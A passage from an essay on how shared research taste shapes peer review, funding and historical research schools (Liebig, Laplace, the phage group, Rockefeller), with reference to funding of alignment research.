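The remedies differ too. A committee can have an applicant's friends leave the room or remove names from applications. These measures don't help an applicant whose approach the reviewer thinks is misguided, because the proposal describes the approach, so that applicant needs a reviewer from a different school of thought.

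Fifteen years later, *Beyond blind faith* (2006), which draws on interviews with 81 members of American funding panels, reported that most research on peer review was still about non-scientific influences such as politics and friendship. By watching committees, Travis and Collins could show how a preference for one's own school operates, but not whether the proposals it favoured were any worse. Finding that out required measuring the quality of both rejected and funded proposals.

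### Expertise and bias at the NIH

The economist Danielle Li found a way to do this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. One NIH reviewer had described the problem in a guide for applicants, writing that to a reviewer who specializes in neurotoxicology and thinks the field is heading that way, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science".

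A reviewer like this may favour neurotoxicologists unfairly, but may also be the only person in the room who can tell a good neurotoxicology proposal from a bad one. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the draft of a later article, separated the two effects by looking at who benefits. Expertise helps strong applicants in the reviewer's area and hurts weak ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart, while bias helps both.

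Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work for its large grants that researchers often publish the study even if they don't get the money. Li therefore matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to papers that the same applicants published soon after the review, and used those papers and their citations to measure the applications' quality.

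Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Since good scientists get cited more, simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have made quality look like favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent reviewers at the NIH serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones.

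Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in the application's quality. But committees were also better at recognizing good work by applicants with a related permanent member. In the published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li again concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about their own area, and that the benefits of expertise weakly outweigh the harm from bias. Excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of NIH-funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

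The draft also has a formal model of why a committee might sensibly listen to a biased reviewer. The reviewer gets a private benefit *B* whenever a project in their own area is funded. If the committee wants to fund any project with an expected quality above *U*, the reviewer will recommend any project in that area above *U* − *B*. The committee knows this but still follows the advice when *B* is small, because the reviewer has information the committee lacks. When *B* is too large, the advice carries too little information to justify funding anything, so even good projects in the reviewer's area lose out.

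In this model, everyone knows that the reviewer is biased and roughly by how much. A group that shares a taste may not know its own bias. If all its members have the same *B*, none of them has any reason to discount another's enthusiasm.

The NIH result supports letting specialists judge their own specialty, but it probably holds less well in conceptual alignment research. Li measured quality mainly by citations, which depend on a field's taste, as do the prizes in the mentoring studies. Some of the specialists' apparent insight into quality could therefore be an ability to predict what their subfield will like.

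At China's National Natural Science Foundation, by contrast, panel members' knowledge of applicants does not seem to have led them to better scientists. Huang (2022) found that applicants with connections to a panel member were more likely to win grants, but the connected researchers had poorer publications than the unconnected ones and were first author on fewer.

All these comparisons include only people who applied. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, by the science writer Jessica Love, Li points out that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. A committee could then fairly reject that field's weak applications. Its decisions would look accurate in data like Li's, even though its reputation for bias had helped make the applications weak.

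### Reviewers who are hard on their own field

Reviewers in an experiment at an American medical school gave lower scores to work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*) helped run a real competition, with cash prizes, for ideas about hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. No evaluator knew who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

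Boudreau and colleagues measured how far each proposal was from an evaluator's own work by having a librarian tag the proposal with standard medical keywords and comparing these with the keywords on the evaluator's papers. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones. That difference was not huge compared with how much scores for the same proposal varied, but it was enough to change who won. Ranking proposals by only their closest evaluators' scores, instead of everyone's, moved the average proposal about 32 places out of 150.

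Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators were marking down their rivals and found none. For instance, senior and junior evaluators behaved alike, and evaluators weren't especially harsh on the work closest to their own. The researchers concluded that experts see more of what could go wrong. For example, anyone can see why a cure would be useful, but only a specialist would know that the proposed measurement doesn't work in mice.

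The two studies measured closeness differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li's. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant, so they presumably found some of that person's work useful. They could also see the applicant's name, and they sat on committees with money to divide among fields. Boudreau and colleagues measured only whether the evaluator and the author worked on the same subject, and people who do can still disagree about much else. Neither study measured taste directly. Citing someone is probably a better sign of shared taste than working on the same subject, though plenty of people cite papers they dislike.

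A group may criticize work on its own topics harshly and still have a strong taste filter. Its members could attack a colleague's argument every week without questioning the assumptions they all share, so the fierceness of their criticism is a misleading measure of the group's openness.

Boudreau and colleagues also measured the novelty of each proposal in the experiment, as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moderately novel proposals did better than those with almost nothing new, but the most novel fifth did worse. After adjusting for the author's record, the topic and the form of the proposal, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel.

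This result is weaker than the one on distance. Boudreau and colleagues could assign evaluators at random, but they couldn't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Without the adjustments, the drop shrinks to a quarter of a point and is hard to distinguish from zero. They also could not rule out that highly novel proposals were worse bets. Most strange ideas are wrong, so a good judge should give them lower scores on average. But if a funder funds only the proposals with the highest average scores, it may reject a few long shots that the field needs.

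### What happens when eminent scientists die

Some of the best evidence on how a dominant taste harms a field comes from fields that suddenly lost a leading scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

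Azoulay and colleagues took each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life and found the articles closest to it in subject. They used an algorithm that compares keywords, titles and abstracts and ignores citations and co-authors. They counted each cluster of articles as one subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields for the scientists who had died.

To estimate how these subfields would have developed if the scientists had not died, they matched the scientists' papers with others from the same journal and year that had similar numbers of citations and authors. The senior author of each matched paper was an elite scientist of similar age who was still alive. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores. One of its matches was a paper on hepatitis C from the same journal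 and year, led by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching produced 31,142 control subfields.

Azoulay and colleagues compared the change in each subfield after the death with the change in its controls over the same years. Papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, excluding papers that also listed the scientist as an author. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. After five years, the additional papers by non-collaborators fully offset the decline in papers by collaborators. Grants followed much the same pattern.

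The fall among collaborators doesn't tell us much about taste, since they had lost a colleague who brought in money and ideas. The rise among non-collaborators is more interesting, because most of them had done little or no work in the subfield before. The scientist's established competitors did not take over. The newcomers' papers were also unusually successful:

| Rank of non-collaborators' papers by long-run citations | Change after the death |
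|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 3% fewer (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 13% more |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 26% more |
| Top 1% | 38% more |

The newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's mainstream questions, but they brought more recent ideas from elsewhere and relied less on the subfield's own literature. Azoulay and colleagues describe the effect as many small changes of direction, with new ideas gaining ground without necessarily displacing older ones. This strongly suggests that the subfield had been missing good ways to answer its own questions.

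Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had held back because they did not want to challenge someone so prominent, not because the eminent scientists were blocking their papers and grants. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review committee in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. The rise was larger where the dead scientist had been especially accomplished, with above-average publications, citations or funding.

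If they are right, much of the filtering happened without any identifiable decision. Applicants also filter themselves out when they avoid a laboratory they expect not to like. A group leader who sincerely welcomes criticism could still be putting people off, and there would be no rejected applications as evidence because those people never applied.

How much newcomers published after a scientist's death also seemed to depend on the researchers who remained. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that, in the subfields of the most eminent scientists, newcomers' output rose by about 7% where researchers mostly wrote papers with one another and about 14% where networks were looser. It also rose less in subfields whose papers were very similar or cited one another heavily. None of these three differences is statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. Entry by newcomers also appeared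 weaker where the dead scientist's collaborators had sat on NIH committees or held a larger share of the subfield's grants.

This doesn't show that science would do better without eminent people. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. The subfields that gained most had been losing momentum before the death. Azoulay and colleagues think the eminent scientists' contributions over a whole career were probably positive. They also think control over entry may even be useful in a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work.

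That last suggestion bears directly on alignment, but they could not test it because every subfield they studied already had an established leader. They also warn against applying their findings to fields structured differently from the life sciences, where researchers tend to cluster in small, partly independent subfields. Succession may favour insiders where research needs expensive equipment, and may be smoother where people work alone or in very small groups, as in pure mathematics.

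Conceptual alignment research looks more like mathematics in this respect. A newcomer needs no laboratory and can post an essay right away, but depends on funders to get paid for writing the next one.

### When a field has few funders

A group can weaken a taste filter by adding judges, if their tastes differ. In a version of the earlier model with several judges, each judge scores every candidate and the group admits the top 10% by average score. Each judge still gives closeness to their own taste a weight of 0.6, and all assess competence equally well.

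| Who judges | Average competence of those admitted |
|---|---|
| One judge | 1.40 |
| Two judges with unrelated tastes | 1.55 |
| Five judges with unrelated tastes | 1.66 |
| Five judges whose tastes have a correlation of 0.8 | 1.45 |

Five judges with unrelated tastes recover about three quarters of the competence lost when one judge chooses alone, because their preferences partly cancel out. Judges from the same school recover very little, even with five of them, so a funder could double its panel and gain almost nothing if it chose new members for what its current members consider good taste.

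Boudreau and colleagues point out, in discussing their own results, that averaging cannot remove a bias that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator misreads highly novel work in the same way, collecting more opinions makes the average score more precise without correcting the error.

The NIH had about 180 standing committees when Li wrote the draft, and these at least spread decisions over thousands of scientists. Alignment research has had nothing like this. For most of its history as a funded field, its largest philanthropic supporter has been Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), whose money has come mainly from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. AI companies also fund a great deal of safety research, but largely by employing the researchers, so a company's own managers decide what gets done. Someone turned down by both a company and the main philanthropic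 funder has few other sources of support.

A large funder can use other people's judgement, as Open Philanthropy did when it had outside researchers review MIRI's technical work in 2016. But the funder still has to choose the reviewers and decide how much weight to give their reviews.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, deals with the problem through its voting rule. Several recommenders evaluate the applicants, and the fund keeps their valuations separate instead of averaging them, so each recommender in effect directs part of the money. The fund says this system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them merely like.

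Suppose four of five recommenders rate a project 2 out of 10 and the fifth rates it 10. Its average is 3.6, so ranking by average would put it below a project that everyone rates 5. Under the fund's rule, it has a good chance of getting money. The rule will sometimes fund one person's bad idea, which the other four could have stopped. It can also fund unusual work that averaging would reject, but only if the fund has picked at least one recommender with unusual taste.

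## Did a strong shared taste help or hinder earlier research schools?

Anyone who runs or funds an alignment group today has to guess whether its taste is good. Historians mostly know which research directions succeeded in older schools, so they can study how a strong shared taste helped a school and what it made the school miss.

### Liebig at Giessen and Thomson at Glasgow

Thomas Thomson opened a chemistry laboratory to students at Glasgow in 1818, and Justus Liebig opened one at Giessen in 1824. Both gave their students pieces of a research programme too big for one chemist. By the 1840s Liebig's school was probably the best in the world for chemistry, while Thomson's had largely collapsed after 1836. *The Chemist Breeders* (Morrell, 1972) tries to explain the difference.

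Both men had strong tastes in research. As a student, Liebig attended the philosopher Schelling's lectures and concluded that Schelling was a fraud. He was much happier in Paris, among chemists who measured things. He then chose organic chemistry while the more active German professors worked on inorganic compounds. Thomson, who had published the first printed account of John Dalton's atomic theory, wanted to confirm William Prout's hypothesis that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's.

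Liebig also had a method that ordinary students could use. To find out what an organic compound contains, a chemist burns it and measures the carbon dioxide that comes off. The Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius collected the gas over mercury and absorbed it in a small bulb of potassium hydroxide, which took great skill. Before 1830 only a handful of the best chemists got accurate results. Liebig passed the gas through five connected glass bulbs of potassium hydroxide solution and weighed them. In 1838 he boasted that Berzelius had spent eighteen months on about 21 analyses of organic acids, while the Giessen laboratory had recently done 72 in three months without a failure.

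Plants and animals contain a huge number of compounds that were then unanalysed, and a student with this apparatus could analyse one and publish the result. By 1846, fifteen students had published 32 papers in a single year in Liebig's own journal, the *Annalen*. Morrell stresses that the method let students who were not brilliant do competent research.

| | Liebig at Giessen | Thomson at Glasgow |
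|---|---|---|
| Field | Organic chemistry, which was new | Salts and gases, then minerals, which strong rivals were already studying |
| Method | Quick and reliable | None that students could depend on |
| Students' results | Appeared in Liebig's journal | Appeared mostly in two books with Thomson as sole author |
| Leader's other duties | Light, at a small university | Lectures to as many as 222 students, and long hours of medical examining |
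| Running costs | The state covered fifteen laboratory students from 1839 | Thomson paid throughout |

Better premises would not have saved Thomson's research school. He was already 58 when Glasgow gave him a new building in 1831. It cost about three times as much as the one Liebig got eight years later, but Thomson's ablest students were soon leaving for Giessen, some with his encouragement.

Liebig did little to select his students. Most of those in his Giessen laboratory lacked the school certificate in classics that the university officially required, and his colleagues complained that he was lowering standards. The course was also extremely cheap. Students trained six days a week for eight or nine months, and those who mastered the basics then had to do original research largely on their own. Giessen's common outlook therefore came more from training than from selection. Students did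 not all absorb it equally, since only about a fifth worked on problems in organic chemistry that Liebig had suggested, and many of the others went into industry or government.

Thomson's taste led him into a serious error. In 1825 he published a table of atomic weights that supported Prout, based on what he described as many thousands of experiments, and said he had perfect confidence in their accuracy. Two years later Berzelius concluded that Thomson had done many of the fundamental experiments at his writing desk. Thomson denied inventing anything, but other chemists' measurements soon showed that his weights were unreliable. Chemists who expect whole numbers can go wrong without dishonesty if they repeat the measurements that come out at 35.4 and keep the ones that come out at 36. Students had contributed many of Thomson's analyses, but the correction came from people outside the laboratory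 who had their own data.

Liebig's school also had a blind spot about fermentation, which Liebig thought was purely chemical decay. In 1839 the *Annalen* printed an anonymous satire, by Liebig and his friend Friedrich Wöhler, on the idea that yeast was alive. A journal that lets students publish quickly also lets their leader ridicule opponents without having to get past a hostile editor. In the following decades Louis Pasteur showed that living yeast does cause alcoholic fermentation. Then in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with cell-free juice pressed from yeast, so Liebig had not been entirely wrong.

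Both schools had a shared taste, so it cannot explain why only one flourished. Liebig's students had a fast method and an almost unlimited number of suitable problems. *Origins and Spread of the ‘Giessen Model’ in University Science* (2023) goes further and treats the emphasis on a great man as outdated. It attributes the rise of Giessen to three features of organic chemistry itself: Liebig's apparatus, the new practice of working out reactions with formulas on paper, and the discovery of isomers, which are compounds made of the same elements in the same proportions but with different properties.

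### Kekulé and the complaints about schools

August Kekulé, who advised escaping "the spirit of the school", turned down an assistantship with Liebig. According to Servos, the chemist Francis Japp later said that if Kekulé had been shortsighted enough to accept, he might have kept producing research "cut to a single pattern". Kekulé instead studied with Jean-Baptiste Dumas and Charles Gerhardt in Paris and Alexander Williamson in London, and said that after this he no longer belonged to any school. He later proposed that carbon atoms form four bonds and that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring.

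Kekulé broke away from Liebig's school by learning from the leaders of other schools. His career therefore supports having several schools, and letting students move between them, more than it supports having none. It also fits what Liénard and colleagues found about life scientists with two dissimilar mentors.

The chemist Henry Armstrong wrote that Wilhelm Ostwald's school of physical chemistry regarded unbelievers as "heretics worthy of the stake", commanded the obedience of the young and controlled most of the journals. Yet Armstrong praised the school of August Wilhelm Hofmann, a devoted pupil of Liebig, for training industrial chemists. Perhaps Hofmann's was a better school, but Armstrong also disagreed with Ostwald about chemistry. Ostwald and his followers correctly held that salts split into electrically charged ions when they dissolve in water, which Armstrong disputed for decades.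 But Ostwald also refused to accept that atoms were real until about 1908. Calling his school a cult would not have helped anyone tell which of its leader's views were right.

Philosophers and historians of science were slow to see any good in research schools. Thomas Kuhn at first treated rival schools as a sign that a science had not yet matured. In the 1970s he conceded that they exist in mature sciences too, but he still thought they were rare there and that their competition usually ended quickly. According to Servos, later historians found that schools with incompatible views of what counts as a proper question or answer could coexist for decades or even generations. They also stopped treating loyalty to a school as an offence against scientific method, and saw that closely focused schools produce many hacks but also regularly produce highly original scientists.

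Servos wonders whether historians have exaggerated the conflict, since quarrels between ambitious leaders make good stories. That seems a fair worry, but it does not affect the defence of schools. However, the nineteenth-century critics and their later opponents were mostly arguing about individuals, and a school can produce original people who all take the same thing for granted. This happened at Arcueil, outside Paris, to a circle that included Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac, the chemist in whose laboratory Liebig had learned to do research.

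### Laplace's circle at Arcueil

Pierre-Simon Laplace had used Newton's law of gravitation to explain the motions of the planets and moons in great detail, and he then wanted to explain matter in much the same way. He pictured light, heat and ordinary matter as made of particles, with forces between them that were strong at tiny distances and vanished at larger ones. These forces were supposed to explain why light bends in glass, why water climbs a narrow tube, why solids hold together and why chemicals react. The historian Robert Fox describes this programme in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Pierre Simon Marquis De Laplace* (2008).

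Eighteenth-century Newtonians had argued without settling exactly how the forces depended on distance. Laplace showed that he could calculate how liquids and light would behave without knowing this, as long as the forces acted only over distances too small to detect. In 1806 and 1807 he used this idea to prove that a liquid's rise in a narrow tube is very nearly inversely proportional to the tube's diameter. Much of his theory of capillary action is still in textbooks.

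Laplace also corrected Newton's formula for the speed of sound, in which *P* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* its density:

$$v_{\text{Newton}} = \sqrt{\frac{P}{\rho}} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{Laplace}} = \sqrt{\gamma\,\frac{P}{\rho}}$$

Newton had assumed that air stays at a constant temperature when a sound wave passes through it. Laplace realized that the wave warms the air as it compresses it, so the air pushes back harder. Correcting for this multiplies Newton's speed by the square root of *γ*, the ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. For air *γ* is about 1.4, which raises the speed by about 18%. Jean-Baptiste Biot, one of Laplace's protégés, published the idea in 1802. Twenty years later Gay-Lussac and a colleague measured *γ* well enough to show that theory and experiment agreed closely.

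Laplace recruited gifted graduates of the École Polytechnique, such as Biot, Siméon Denis Poisson and Étienne-Louis Malus, through patronage. He directed them to problems he chose, and often helped them get jobs in return. From 1806 he lived next door to the chemist Claude Louis Berthollet at Arcueil, where the young men could use Berthollet's private laboratory and join weekend house parties with the leading scientists of Paris. Biot later recalled that Laplace's young companions were like "so many adopted children of his thought".

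Laplace also had great influence over the prize competitions of the French Institute. In 1808 the Institute offered a prize for a mathematical study of double refraction, the splitting of a ray of light in two by certain crystals. Christiaan Huygens had explained the path of the second ray in the seventeenth century by treating light as a wave, and new English measurements had confirmed his rule. Fox thinks the competition was meant to produce an equally good explanation based on particles, and that Laplace already had Malus in mind to provide it. Malus won. While working on the question, he also discovered that reflection can polarize light, which was important whichever theory of light was right.

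The particle explanation had an obvious weakness. It matched Huygens's rule only by assuming forces that varied with direction inside the crystal, and there was no independent reason to think such forces existed. Thomas Young, the main English supporter of waves, pointed out that Huygens's ellipsoid had been the shape of an actual wave, whereas Laplace had turned it into a mathematical device with no physical meaning. Fox says people readily overlooked such objections while Laplace dominated French physics.

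A competition on the heat of gases did more damage. The winners, François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard, did their experiments at Arcueil and reported in 1813 that a given mass of air takes less heat to warm when it is compressed. They were wrong, but Laplace relied on their figure when he calculated *γ* in 1816. He got 1.5, while the measured speed of sound required 1.43, and Fox attributes the near agreement to luck. In the 1820s Laplace's new theory of heat agreed with the same faulty measurements, so Arcueil had produced both the theory and the evidence that seemed to confirm it.

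Laplace's control was never complete. Joseph Fourier, who worked quite differently, won a prize in 1811 for a theory of how heat spreads through solids, though it stayed unpublished until the mid-1820s. Sophie Germain broke openly with Laplace's approach in the theory of vibrating surfaces that won her a prize in 1816.

The most serious challenge came from Augustin Fresnel, a road engineer who revived the wave theory of light. In 1819 he won the Academy of Sciences' prize for work on diffraction, the way light spreads around the edge of an obstacle. All five judges had belonged to the Arcueil circle. One of them, Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which sounded absurd. Another judge, François Arago, had the experiment done, and the spot was there. The Academy describes this as the moment when opinion turned,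 though it notes that some historians think the story is embellished. Biot openly resisted the wave theory into the 1820s.

Still, judges from one school gave the prize to Fresnel, its most dangerous opponent, which shows that a decisive experiment can outweigh a shared taste. Fresnel's alliance with Arago, who championed the wave theory, also mattered. *Editing out caloric* (2000) finds that the two men came from different traditions, held very different ideas of what light was and never fully agreed. They were able to overturn the established view without sharing a taste, and their results outlasted the alliance, which broke up after 1821.

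Laplace's theory of heat lost support at about the same time. Two French experimenters criticized it in 1819, and in 1822 Fourier published a theory that did not rely on it. When Laplace produced his most elaborate version in the early 1820s, hardly anyone responded. Even Poisson, his most loyal pupil, rederived the main results without Laplace's account of how heat moves between particles. All this happened before Laplace died in 1827. In the life-science subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, by contrast, outsiders moved in after the leading scientist's death.

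Some of Laplace's physics survived the collapse. Príncipe (2015), in *La physique laplacienne dans la seconde moitié du XIXe siècle*, shows that Joseph Boussinesq developed Laplace's molecular physics in the second half of the century and made important contributions to the study of elasticity and moving fluids. Fox believes that mathematics and experiment would have come together in French physics without Laplace, although nobody did more to unite them. The school seems to have gained perhaps a decade of rapid progress on capillary action, sound and optics, but most of the best young physicists in Paris spent those years trying to fit light and heat into a theory that didn't suit them.

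### The phage group

Max Delbrück, who told Seymour Benzer to stop writing so many papers, was a physicist by training who came to biology looking for the simplest thing that reproduces. He settled on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage enters a bacterium, and within about half an hour the cell bursts and releases perhaps a hundred new phages. Each one makes a visible hole in a layer of bacteria on a dish, so a researcher can count the viruses by eye by the next day. Phages gave biologists a cheap, quick method that a newcomer could learn in weeks, as Liebig's bulbs had done for chemists.

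In the early 1940s each laboratory had its own phages, so nobody could easily compare results. In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven of them, called T1 to T7, all grown on the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* under the same conditions. This agreement became known as the phage treaty. The next summer he started a course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, which taught the methods to newcomers for the next 25 years. The students, several of them physicists, also picked up Delbrück's liking for simple experiments with countable results and some of his skepticism about what people told him.

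The group was too scattered to be a research school in Geison's strict sense, and Delbrück had no power to enforce the treaty. People joined because they liked the work and the company. This was a mild taste filter, but it probably put off biochemists, since Delbrück had little interest in the chemistry inside the cell.

In 1943, before the treaty, Delbrück and Salvador Luria had already settled whether bacteria become resistant to a phage through contact with it or through earlier mutations. They grew many small separate cultures, exposed each to the phage and counted the survivors. If contact caused resistance, every bacterium would have the same small chance of surviving, and the counts would vary little between cultures, with a variance about equal to their mean. If mutations happened before exposure, a culture in which one occurred early in its growth would contain many resistant descendants,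 while most cultures would have few or none. The variance was far greater than the mean, so the mutations had come first.

In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used the phage T2 to find out which part of a phage carries its genes. They labelled the DNA of some phages with radioactive phosphorus and the protein of others with radioactive sulphur, let the phages infect bacteria, and then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever remained outside the cells. Most of the DNA had entered the cells, and most of the protein had stayed outside. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

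Delbrück was wrong about lysogeny, in which a virus lies dormant inside a bacterium. The bacterium copies the virus's genes along with its own, and occasionally one of its descendants bursts and releases phages. Researchers had reported this since the 1920s, and Eugène and Élisabeth Wollman had studied it at the Institut Pasteur in Paris until the Nazis deported and murdered them. Delbrück didn't believe in it and suspected that the cultures were contaminated with ordinary phages.

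This was a reasonable suspicion at the time, because contamination was common and the early experiments had not ruled it out. But the treaty made the mistake very hard for the group to find. T1 to T7 all kill the cells they successfully infect, and none of them lies dormant, so the more carefully Delbrück's colleagues worked with them, the more evidence they collected that phages simply kill. The geneticists who studied bacterial mating used another strain of *E. coli*, K-12. Around 1950 Esther Lederberg discovered that K-12 had been carrying a dormant phage all along.

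André Lwoff, also at the Institut Pasteur, settled the question in about 1950. He and Antoinette Gutmann placed a single bacterium of a different species in a tiny drop of liquid and watched it divide, removing one of the two daughter cells each time. They followed it through nineteen divisions and found no phage in the liquid, so outside contamination could not be sustaining the infection. Yet the descendants could still produce phages, and occasionally one burst and released them. Soon afterwards Lwoff and two other colleagues found that ultraviolet light made almost every cell in a culture burst and release phages at once. Delbrück accepted the result.

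By then Delbrück had doubted lysogeny for roughly a decade. The mistake did less harm to biology as a whole, because the Paris laboratory had its own tastes and its own bacteria. Its work on dormant viruses contributed directly to François Jacob and Jacques Monod's explanation of how cells switch genes on and off, for which they and Lwoff won a Nobel Prize four years before Delbrück won his. If the treaty had covered everyone, the mistake could have lasted much longer. So a group can benefit greatly from agreeing to study a narrow range of material, as long as somebody outside the group is working on something else.

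### The Rockefeller Institute

*Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) calls six organizations "national champions" for their many major biomedical discoveries: the Institut Pasteur, Cambridge, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, Caltech, the Johns Hopkins medical school and the Rockefeller Institute in New York, now Rockefeller University. The Rockefeller Institute was much smaller than most of the others but had the most discoveries.

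Hollingsworth and colleagues studied about 200 research organizations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They counted a discovery as major if it won, or came close to winning, one of several leading prizes. They then reconstructed what the laboratory was like at the time of the discovery. For comparison, they also examined well-regarded organizations whose scientists, some of them members of national academies, had rarely made major discoveries.

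The organizations that made repeated discoveries had a moderate variety of scientific backgrounds and a lot of contact among their scientists. They ate together, met to discuss new papers and wrote papers with people in other fields. Some of the comparison organizations had many kinds of specialists, but sharp boundaries between departments kept them apart, and each department hired people much like those it already had. Hollingsworth also thinks an organization can have too much variety, leaving its members unable to understand one another.

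The Rockefeller Institute started with a fairly uniform group in charge. Its scientific advisers in 1901 had all trained in pathology, trusted one another and agreed that studying bacteria was the best way to attack disease. They recruited a very mixed staff, partly because established American professors would not give up secure jobs for a risky new institute. The first director, Simon Flexner, instead hired able people from outside the leading universities, many of them from abroad. Early recruits came from France, Austria, Japan, Russia and Germany. Several were Jewish at a time when antisemitism in America was strong. Flexner did not divide them into academic departments, and because the institute had no undergraduates to teach, it could ignore whole fields and move quickly into new ones.

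The advisers shared a firm idea of what good medical research looked like and judged recruits by it, but left plenty of room for disagreement about problems and methods. This suggests that a group can filter strictly for quality and loosely for outlook, at least if its leaders can tell the two apart.

The history of DNA shows what the mixture could achieve and how slowly it sometimes worked. Phoebus Levene, an early Rockefeller recruit, worked out much of the chemistry of DNA, but he also popularized the idea that it was a dull repetition of the same four units. Many biologists concluded that genes must be made of protein. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues, also at Rockefeller, produced the best evidence against this view when they showed that DNA could pass an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Alfred Mirsky, a leading critic of their evidence at the same institute,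 replied that traces of protein might be responsible. Many biologists, including most of the phage group, did not take DNA seriously as the genetic material until Hershey and Chase's experiment in 1952.

Hollingsworth's conclusion is plausible, but it partly follows from the definitions. A discovery counted as major only if scientists in many fields found it useful, which probably favored organizations that mixed fields. Hollingsworth also defines excessive variety as so much that people can no longer communicate effectively. A thriving institute therefore can't have had too much variety, however mixed its staff, so the definition gives anyone planning a new institute little help in deciding how much is too much.

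A comparison group is still much better evidence than stories about famous laboratories. The difference in how much contact people had is probably the safest finding, since researchers can check how many departments an institution had and who wrote papers with whom. Rockefeller also had a generous endowment and complete freedom in hiring, which must have made it easier to recruit unusual people and wait for results.

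### The schools that nobody remembers

We know about Thomson's failure largely because he was already well known. He had written a best-selling textbook and edited a journal, and he left letters all over Scotland. Even so, according to Morrell, historians ignored him for almost a century. Morrell could rely mostly on existing books for Liebig but had to search manuscripts for Thomson. A less prominent chemist who had eight students working on a bad idea in 1825 would probably have left almost no record.

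This makes it risky to study only famous schools to learn why schools succeed. Suppose 300 schools with a strong shared taste and 100 with a loose one start up over a century, and each has a 5% chance of becoming famous. Historians will later know of about fifteen famous schools with a strong taste and five with a loose one. Three quarters of the famous schools will have had a strong taste, even though it made no difference to their success. To avoid this mistake, a historian would need to know how many schools of each kind began, and nobody has those numbers.

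Morrell compares the schools against a general description of an ideal research school, with its leader, method, journal and so on, but admits that this description tends to be an idealized account of Liebig's success. Thomson is bound to do badly by that standard. He looks better if the aim of a school is to train people for industry. Liebig himself gave much of the credit for the chemical factories around Glasgow to the training provided by Thomson and his former student Thomas Graham.

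Opinions about a school's ideas can also change. Prout's hypothesis long looked like a mistake, because careful measurements put chlorine at about 35.5 times the weight of hydrogen. In the twentieth century, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout had been partly right, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos later used his hypothesis as an example of an idea worth pursuing despite much contrary evidence. Thomson's taste in problems looks better now than it did in 1850, although his measurements were still bad.

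Servos raises this difficulty too. Historians no longer criticize scientists for backing the wrong theory, but they still call some schools successes and others failures, and their standards may be no more reliable than those of earlier generations. Hollingsworth's reliance on prizes has the same weakness as that of the mentoring studies. The comparison group helps, but it included only institutions with excellent reputations, so it leaves out strongly united laboratories that did poor work and closed after a few years.

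## When do models of science favour agreement, and when variety?

Historians can't rerun the 1820s with someone else in Liebig's place, and they don't know how many research schools started up and disappeared. A modeller can decide in advance which approach is right, simulate the same community thousands of times and count how often it succeeds. But the result depends on the model's assumptions, and a small change in them can make agreement look better than variety.

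### Dividing ten researchers between two approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

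Each chemist has made a sensible choice, but the tenth person on one approach usually adds less than the first person on another. Kitcher described this with return functions, which give an approach's chance of success when *n* people work on it. Suppose ten researchers can choose between approaches A and B, with

$$p_A(n) = 0.6\,\frac{n}{n+1} \qquad\qquad p_B(n) = 0.4\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

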